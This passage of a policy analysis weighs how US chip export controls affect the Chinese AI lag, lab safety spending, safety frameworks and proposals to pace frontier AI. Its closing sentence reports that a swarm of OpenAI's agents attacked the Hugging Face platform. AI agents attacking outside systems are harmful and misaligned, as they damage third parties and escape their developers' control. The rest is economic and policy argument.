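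Estimates of the Chinese lag vary much more, partly because people measure different things. The simplest method is to take a Chinese model's score and find the first American model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

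The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared AI models using a statistical method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

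The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the same model was only about two months behind. CAISI included tests whose questions are not public, so developers could not train for them. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern more generally, estimating a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

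Percentages can make the gap look smaller still, because every model scores well on an easy test. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reported in April that the gap had largely closed, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a set of science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a private programming test they scored 44% and 78%.

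All these estimates are backward-looking. Estimating how long a Chinese lab will need to reach the best American model of today requires a forecast. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, but thought Moonshot would need about 8.6 months from the April 2026 launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match that model. The second figure is larger because Chinese scores on Epoch's index had been rising more slowly than American ones.

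| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' main index, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 |
| scaling01 | Forecast for Moonshot to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 |

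Hacking ability, which worries governments most, shows one of the larger gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by that much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, also found K3 well below the frontier.

All of these figures measure the time between public releases, so a home lab that spends two more months on testing makes the Chinese lag look shorter. If relief worked as its supporters hope and the home labs slowed down, the published gap would shrink, and critics might conclude that the controls had failed.

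The leading home labs are usually one or two months apart at most, while the best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind them, so the closest competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic is usually American. This was less clear in October, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best models at the time. That briefly put a Chinese lab second on the index, and in the race models, a control can ease the pressure most when the foreign rival is second.

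Chinese competition matters more to American developers that are behind the leaders. In July, scaling01 found that Google's trend on the same index was already behind that of the Chinese labs. Chinese labs also lead in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A tighter control might therefore have little effect on OpenAI's plans but quite a large one on those of an American company that releases open-weight models.

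On balance, the record since 2022 fits the third hypothesis best. The labs sped up both after controls were tightened and after they were loosened, and they reacted more strongly to one another than to DeepSeek. But a control that changed a lab's pace by 5% wouldn't be detectable in figures that rise by more than 50% a year, so the record is evidence only against large effects. Nor can we tell from it whether the labs would have slowed down together if they had been able to.

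### Chinese delays in late 2026

The latest tightening may give a clearer test, because Chinese labs are already reporting trouble. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new limits on rented compute could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects a gap of a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

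Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba has said publicly that it expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

The rule on remote access can explain only part of this. It had been in force for a week when the report about Z.ai appeared, and one person quoted there blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic built themselves. A lab that is late also has an obvious reason to blame the US government.

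In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives the most quoted forecast, a lag of up to nine months. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its parameters came out, and K3.1 Pro was about two. If Moonshot's next model were equally good but came six months late, and the American labs kept up their pace, it would be eight or nine months behind. This assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas compute and finds no substitute, so it is closer to a worst case than to a best guess. Even then, the lag would be only slightly longer than the one CAISI measured in the spring.

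The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have already been sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. If the home labs take up that capacity, the rents hypothesis would have slightly more support.

It is much too early to tell how the home labs will respond. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted on 18 November that Google was speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, but Google must have trained that model well before the rule took effect on 19 November. Companies will publish their first spending plans since the rule in early 2027, and models whose training began after it will probably come later.

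### How long the advantage would last

A longer lead can ease the pressure on the home labs only while it lasts. Chinese-made chips, better use of the chips China already has, and smuggling could each shorten it.

Huawei already makes too few AI chips to meet Chinese demand, and it cannot easily make many more. Export controls bar China's chip factories from buying ASML's most advanced machines, so they make fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is also scarce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that the computing power Huawei produces each year would grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's, falling from about 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

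Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and is faster in total than Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same generation, though it uses about four times as much electricity. That is less of a drawback in China, where power is plentiful. Training models on Huawei's chips has been harder than running finished ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia's.

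How fast Chinese chip production must grow to make up for stricter enforcement depends on how much compute China loses. In the earlier calculation, stricter enforcement reduced China's compute by 46%, or about six months of growth. If new factories then let Chinese compute double every six months instead of every seven, China would need about three years to get back to where it would have been. If compute doubled every five months, China would need 16 months.

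Better methods shorten the setback from the start. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If Chinese labs improve at that rate while their compute doubles every seven months, the 46% loss would delay them by about 3.3 months instead of six. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November, may be an example of such improvement. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it matches models three or four times its size. American labs can use better methods too, so efficiency helps a Chinese lab reach today's frontier sooner but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

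A Chinese lab that distils Claude or GPT can only copy what Anthropic or OpenAI has released, so if the home labs slowed down, some Chinese labs would too.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many would help one or two labs but fall well short of what a national industry needs. Chips rented abroad were probably the bigger gap in the controls, at least until November 2026, and smuggling may grow now that renting is harder.

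Critics such as Huang say the controls themselves will end the advantage by pushing China to make its own chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the latest limits hurt Chinese labs in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop advanced chips. The Chinese importers that increased their research after the 2007 restrictions are evidence for this view.

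Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a state investment fund for the industry in 2014, and in 2026 it held back imports of the H200 even though the United States had licensed them. They argue that China will replace Nvidia as soon as it can, whatever the United States allows, and that selling it chips in the meantime only makes Chinese labs stronger.

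The reply is convincing about the government but less so about Chinese companies. Without the controls, Alibaba and Moonshot would mostly buy from Nvidia, because its chips are better and their engineers know its software. The controls turned such companies into reluctant customers of Huawei, which gained revenue and many programmers with a reason to make its chips work. But Huawei also needs chipmaking tools, which money and programmers cannot quickly supply. If the limits on tools hold, Huawei may have more customers than it can serve. If Chinese toolmakers catch up, the extra demand created by the chip ban will help Huawei expand much faster.

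## What is known about safety effort under competition

A lab can keep to its release schedule and still take more or less care, so spending and release dates cannot show whether competition affects safety effort. Possible measures of care are the compute, staff and money a lab gives to safety work, the time it spends testing a model, and the evaluations it publishes. The best recent figure is for compute, but it covers only one lab for one week.

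### What the labs disclose

Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). About 12% went to AI-driven research, which may have included some safety work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

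The 6% is a rough figure based on best-effort labels, and it leaves out the compute that serves customers (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If research took the other 73%, safety took a little over 4% of the total. That would be roughly $240 million of the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter.

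A year earlier, the company's quarterly spending was $1.39 billion. Even if the safety share had halved since then, spending on safety compute would have doubled.

A low share of compute for safety research also does not necessarily mean a low share of effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic as saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher studying how a finished model misbehaves may need far fewer chips than one training its successor.

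Still, 6% is well below what some people have asked for or promised. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received close to that amount.

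The other leading labs do not seem to publish a figure comparable to Anthropic's. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they do not list safety separately.

Safety staffing and spending are hard to compare across labs because each lab can define safety work differently. An engineer who builds a filter against misuse might count as safety staff at one lab and product staff at another. Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, used a language model to sort the titles of labs' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a list of papers and a company blog are not equivalent sources. Competition could also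 distort the count. If a lab stopped publishing its capability research to keep it from rivals, safety would make up a larger share of its published work even if the lab did no more safety research.

The evidence on testing time is mostly about OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but some had less than a week with o3, as OpenAI competed with American rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. Automated tests, which do in hours what once took people weeks, may explain some of the difference. Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up.

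Labs differ in when they publish safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish theirs on the day of release, though OpenAI has made exceptions. All these labs faced the same export controls and the same Chinese competitors, so neither can explain these differences.

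### Where more safety compute would come from

Gan asks whether a lab that does more safety work should take the compute from its customers or from its own capability researchers. The hypothetical lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. The 18-month takeoff period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's race model.

If customers give up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab does most of the extra safety work early, when what it learns can protect against more of the later danger. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. In a version where the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, doing most of the extra work early lowers it to 14%.

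Moving compute from capability research to safety work slows the lab down, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking the compute from customers instead leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. Gan finds that capability research is the better source once it uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute, because losing a little then causes only a short delay. Anthropic may be above that level, since 73% of its compute does not go to paying customers, but that share also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

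The filing also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what was available, and it calls Anthropic "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than its customers would buy because it values compute for research above the revenue that compute would earn, partly to stay ahead of rivals. If denying chips to foreign rivals left more for a lab with these priorities, it would probably put much of the gain into research.

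Even splitting the extra chips in the usual proportions would favour capabilities in this model, because capability research speeds up with the amount of compute it gets, whereas safety research depends on its share. If a control gave the lab 7.7% more compute, the earlier estimate for stricter enforcement, and the shares stayed the same, capability research would run 3.8% faster and safety research no faster. To learn as much about safety per step of capability progress as before, the lab would need to put about 16% of the extra compute into safety, over three times the usual share. It would need less if safety research also benefited from the amount of compute, as in a variant that Gan considers.

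### What the safety frameworks allow

The leading labs have published frameworks that specify the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Several of these frameworks let a lab do less if its competitors do less, so they are unusually direct evidence of whose conduct the labs worry about.

| Framework | What the lab is responding to | What it may do | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its limits in an emergency, in consultation with governments | A "rogue state" is the example |
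| Anthropic, October 2024 | A developer that reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, admit the risk and press Washington to regulate | No country named |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers that do not adopt similar measures | Reconsider adopting its own | No country named |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer that releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | No country named |
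| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competitors that it does not believe it leads | Carry on instead of pausing | No country named |

OpenAI's clause applies if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the clause is probably still in force.

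Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company reasoned that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones. Anthropic warns in the policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

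City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that under the new policy, pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors. The headline names OpenAI, an American rival, but the policy's reasoning covers any developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

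A tighter chip ban would affect these two policies differently. Anthropic's policy depends on whether Anthropic is ahead, so its closest rival matters most. In 2026 that rival was usually OpenAI or Google, one or two months away at most. Setting every Chinese lab back by six months would not give Anthropic a lead over either company.

OpenAI's clause depends on the least careful developer that can build a high-risk system, even one well behind the frontier. A Chinese lab could meet that description by releasing an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. A ban that delayed the release would also delay when OpenAI could invoke the clause. But an American developer could also trigger it. If four American and three Chinese developers each had an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 52%. Without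 the Chinese developers, it is still 34%.

OpenAI has promised to announce the change if it ever uses the clause, and the announcement should help outsiders work out which developer prompted it. That would be better evidence than the clause's wording, which lawyers may have kept general for reasons unrelated to China.

### What experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

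Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance that such a race would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities had the same severity score but a higher estimated chance of catastrophe, 21.5%.

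The experts thought practical measures would help with competition more than with some other risks. With such measures, they still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Competition was not one of the five, so its estimated chance must have fallen to between 5% and 10%.

A serious drawback of the study for the question of export controls is that its definition covers both races between AI developers and races between states. An expert worried about OpenAI and Google would give the same high rating as one worried about the United States and China, even if they disagreed completely about chip controls. The percentages are also averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies. A catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, thresholds that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may not be equivalent.

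The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, also warns that competition can lead developers to spend less time and money on reducing risks. It reviews existing research and does not poll its contributors, so its agreement with the Delphi study is not an independent measurement. Many of the same papers and incidents probably shaped both.

### How denial could change safety effort

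A control could affect safety work through money, fear of China, the price of compute or the size of the prize. Each would leave a somewhat different trace:

| What the control changes | Total safety compute | Safety share | Testing time | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has more money | Rises | Little change | Little change, or longer | Labs short of cash |
| The lab fears Chinese rivals less | Rises | Rises | Longer | Labs whose closest rival is Chinese |
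| Compute becomes cheaper | Probably rises | Could rise or fall | Little change | Labs that rent chips at market prices |
| The prize grows | Could rise or fall | Falls | Shorter | Labs level with one another at the front |

Timing would also help distinguish these explanations, as it would with investment. If OpenAI shortened its safety tests the month after controls were tightened, before its revenue or chip costs had changed, a larger prize would be the more likely explanation.

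Total safety compute is the least useful column, because it could rise in all four cases. Safety's share of research compute is more useful, but only for detecting large changes. Suppose a lab that uses 6% of its research compute for safety gets 7.7% more research compute. If all of the increase goes to capability work, the safety share drops to 5.6%, a change that best-effort labels for a single week could easily miss. If all of it goes to safety, the share more than doubles, to 12.7%.

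Telling the explanations apart would therefore require regular figures from several labs before and after a change in the rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and outside customers. Auditors would check that the compute they could see was used as the company claimed, and that the company had no hidden compute. They would also have to decide what counts as safety research, since some of it also makes models more capable.

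If all five home labs had published such figures since 2025, researchers could compare labs that have close Chinese competitors with labs that don't. They have only one week of figures, from Anthropic, so they cannot even tell whether its safety share is rising or falling.

### When safety pays

Competition can also reward safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a theoretical market in which one company supplies an AI model and several others use it to serve customers. A travel agency, for example, might run a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Each mistake costs the agency money or damages its reputation, and more safety training makes mistakes rarer.

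An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer but it can't collect the full benefit in fees. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, though strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

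Tsoy does not consider export controls, but in the earlier example with two home labs, a lab's gain from cutting its unit cost rose from 30 to 37.5 under partial denial. If accidents are part of that cost, the lab would also gain 25% more from preventing them, because it would be serving more customers. Protection from Chinese rivals could therefore encourage safety work on the kinds of mistakes customers notice, even as it made the labs compete harder.

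Lawsuits and customers seem to influence the labs. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Anthropic has long presented itself to businesses as the more careful choice. But customers do not always punish a careless lab. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

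Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophes, where market incentives for safety are much weaker because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. Removing the risk would be worth $10 billion to society but only about $1 billion to the lab's shareholders. If a technology control raised the lab's value by a fifth, the shareholders would have reason to spend up to $1.2 billion, still far less than the $10 billion benefit to society.

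## Whether controls help or hinder agreement among the labs

A lab that slows down alone risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that does not. An agreement among the labs, or a rule that binds them all, would remove that risk. Supporters of strict export controls argue that either is more likely if Chinese labs are far behind.

### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument most fully. The company published it on 14 May, during a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to a Fudan University page. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that such a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety tests. Governments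 might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

For controls to make the home labs more cautious, four things must be true:

1. Close pursuit by China makes the labs and their government unwilling to slow down.
2. Controls lengthen the American lead.
3. The United States can turn a longer lead into safety.
4. The labs will use it that way, or the government will make them.

On the second premise, Anthropic's figure looks optimistic. The best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind, and stricter enforcement might set Chinese labs back by another three to six. The total would be six to 14 months, which barely reaches Anthropic's range. The company also counts on stopping distillation. That could add to the lead, but distillation is harder to police than chip sales.

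Anthropic also expects the lead to compound. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods, and better models then help build their successors. But the lead compounds only while domestic labs keep putting their compute into capabilities. A lab that diverts compute to safety gives up some of the growth in the lead that was supposed to let it be cautious.

### Why an outsider makes agreement harder

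The first premise resembles a problem that cartels face. A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to produce less so they can charge more. When the price rises, producers outside the cartel sell more and take some of the gain. Home labs that agreed to hold back would face the same problem with a Chinese lab that had not joined the agreement.

The earlier example with two home labs and one foreign lab shows how strict a control would have to be. Suppose the home labs agree to limit their sales and share the profit equally:

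| | No control | Foreign lab's cost rises to 40 | Foreign lab shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each home lab without an agreement | 400 | 625 | 711 |
| Profit of each home lab with an agreement | 356 | 556 | 800 |
| Market price without an agreement | 40 | 45 | 46.7 |
| Market price with an agreement | 46.7 | 53.3 | 60 |

With no control, the agreement hurts the home labs. They cut their combined sales from 40 to 26.7, and the foreign lab raises its own from 20 to 26.7. The foreign lab's profit rises from 400 to 711, while each home lab's profit falls by a ninth. Under partial denial, the agreement still lowers the home labs' profits by a ninth. It becomes profitable for them only when the foreign lab's unit cost passes about 53. If the home labs were competing, the foreign lab would stop selling at a unit cost of about 47, but the agreement raises the price and would draw it back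 into the market.

So the cartel argument supports very strict controls better than moderate ones. It also leaves out the purpose of a pacing agreement, which is to reduce the danger the labs face, and they might think that worth a ninth of their profits. A Chinese lab that is months behind cannot immediately take over the most demanding customers, so the home labs have some room to slow down even if that lab never signs.

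### Which rival the labs worry about

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the home labs' closest rivals are usually one another. Anthropic writes at length about pressure from Chinese labs but very little about the pressure American labs put on each other. Even in its favourable scenario, several American labs are at the frontier. A control can remove the outsider in the cartel example, but each member would still gain by breaking the agreement.

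Supporters of controls can reply that China matters more to Washington than to the labs. A law could stop American labs from undercutting one another, but officials may refuse to pass one while China is close behind. Vice President JD Vance gave some evidence for this in May 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he did not know whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, because China might not pause too.

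But officials could keep citing China as a reason to refuse limits, however far behind it is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments have been giving up safety rules in the belief that this will win them a lasting lead, even though AI capabilities spread too quickly for any lead to last. If that is right, the fear of China does not depend closely on the size of the gap. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy also combined slowing China with helping American companies pursue artificial general intelligence.

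The Trump administration's conduct in December 2025 fits this objection. On 8 December, Trump agreed to let China buy H200 chips. Three days later he signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with the country's adversaries. An administration that mainly feared a shrinking lead would have had little reason to sell the chips. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, after a summer of serious AI incidents, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, and that he increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A president who thinks that way may become less willing to accept limits as the lead grows, because he has more to lose.

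Still, a larger lead would take a good argument away from opponents of regulation. That might persuade a few hesitant members of Congress, even if it did not persuade the White House.

### What the United States could do with its compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) carefully defends the third premise, that a lead can be turned into safety. Parrack puts America's advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and considers it far more valuable than a few months' lead in research. Pacing could then mean capping the compute each lab may use for research while companies continue to sell their existing models.

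A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because researchers cannot simply divide every problem among more machines, Parrack estimates that this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If that relationship holds for smaller advantages, an American lab could choose among these options:

| Research compute, compared with the Chinese lab | Share of the American lab's compute | Research speed, compared with the Chinese lab | Compute left over |
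|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times | None |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times | 43% |
| The same | 29% | The same | 71% |

In the middle row, the lab could keep pulling ahead while leaving 43% of its compute for safety, security and customers. For comparison, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in the only week for which it has published a figure.

The same arithmetic shows why a lab would not do this alone. If one American lab moved to the bottom row and an equal American rival stayed in the top one, the rival's research would go 1.9 times as fast as the first lab's. Parrack shows that the United States could withstand a cap, but not that the labs would accept one without a law.

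Rivalry among American labs also lowers one of Parrack's estimates. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American lab matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running AI as China would. This assumes that the United States starts with nine times China's compute and that only one lab does the matching, which gives (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17. If five American labs each matched China, the ratio would fall to 13. That is still a huge advantage, so pacing would remain feasible, but the extra labs would use up compute by duplicating one another's work.

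Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. If five American labs shared nine units of compute equally and a single Chinese project had one, each American lab would have only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project and would do research about 1.35 times as fast. A control that pushed Beijing to concentrate its scarce chips in one project could therefore shrink each American lab's advantage even as the ratio of American to Chinese compute grew.

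Parrack also questions whether labs would lose much time by pacing themselves. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by late October 2026. A lab that moved more steadily might avoid some of these delays. Time spent on security also protects the lead, which could disappear suddenly if China can steal model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model.

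### Whether they would spend it on caution

The fourth premise has the least support. Anthropic says that a long lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI, but it does not promise to slow down once the lead exists. In its favourable scenario, American companies use their advantage to sell AI around the world and strengthen cyber defence, and the lead keeps growing.

The company also argues that "race" is a misleading word because the contest has no finish line. That may well be true, but without a finish line it is harder to use the lead to slow down. A government can always find a reason to save the lead for later, and labs told to stay ahead get no signal that they may ease off.

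In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a company that leads speeds up the whole field, though it can also draw its competitors towards safer practices more effectively. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, since the company has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the strategy sets off two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because even the best of today's safety practices are badly inadequate.

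A defender of controls could answer that nobody needs to trust the labs. The government could impose strict controls and a domestic speed limit together, so that the lead over foreign rivals would offset the slowdown from the limit. This argument is much better than one that relies on the labs' good intentions, but it also means that controls alone would not bring the benefit. If Congress passed the chip bills and dropped the speed limit, the labs would have a longer lead and no new obligation to slow down.

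### How much time a lead buys

Even a lab or government determined to spend the whole lead on safety might find it too short. Suppose American labs work at half speed until Chinese labs draw level. The delay they gain depends on the lead and on how fast the Chinese labs move:

| American lead at the start | Delay gained if Chinese labs keep up today's frontier pace | Delay gained if they manage 80% of it |
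|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 40 months |

If American labs start with a six-month lead and slow to half pace, Chinese labs at full pace catch up in a year. At 80% of full pace, they take 20 months. Controls therefore help in two ways, by lengthening the initial lead and by making it shrink more slowly.

Whether such delays are long enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough to teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong. If so, a control that added six months would be well worth having.

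Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. On this view, even the table's best case of 40 months might not be enough.

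Lifland's alternative still includes controls, but they would matter most after diplomacy had failed. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

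The two sides disagree mainly about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Studying chip policy cannot settle that disagreement. A partial slowdown might be worth having even if Lifland is right about the total. Six months is too short to solve a problem that needs ten years, but a lab could fix the most dangerous gaps in its security in that time.

### The calls for pacing in autumn 2026

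The labs' recent proposals test whether pressure from China keeps them from talking about restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to make pacing automated AI development possible. Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

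*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company owns the xAI lab, responded favourably to the call within days. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it.

Amodei spoke up when Chinese labs were in close pursuit. Chinese customers could still license the H200, the rule on remote access was two months away, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had narrowed the Chinese lag in July. On the first premise, this should have made the heads of the American labs quieter than usual about slowing down. Amodei gave two reasons for speaking up, and neither concerned a change in the controls. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer.

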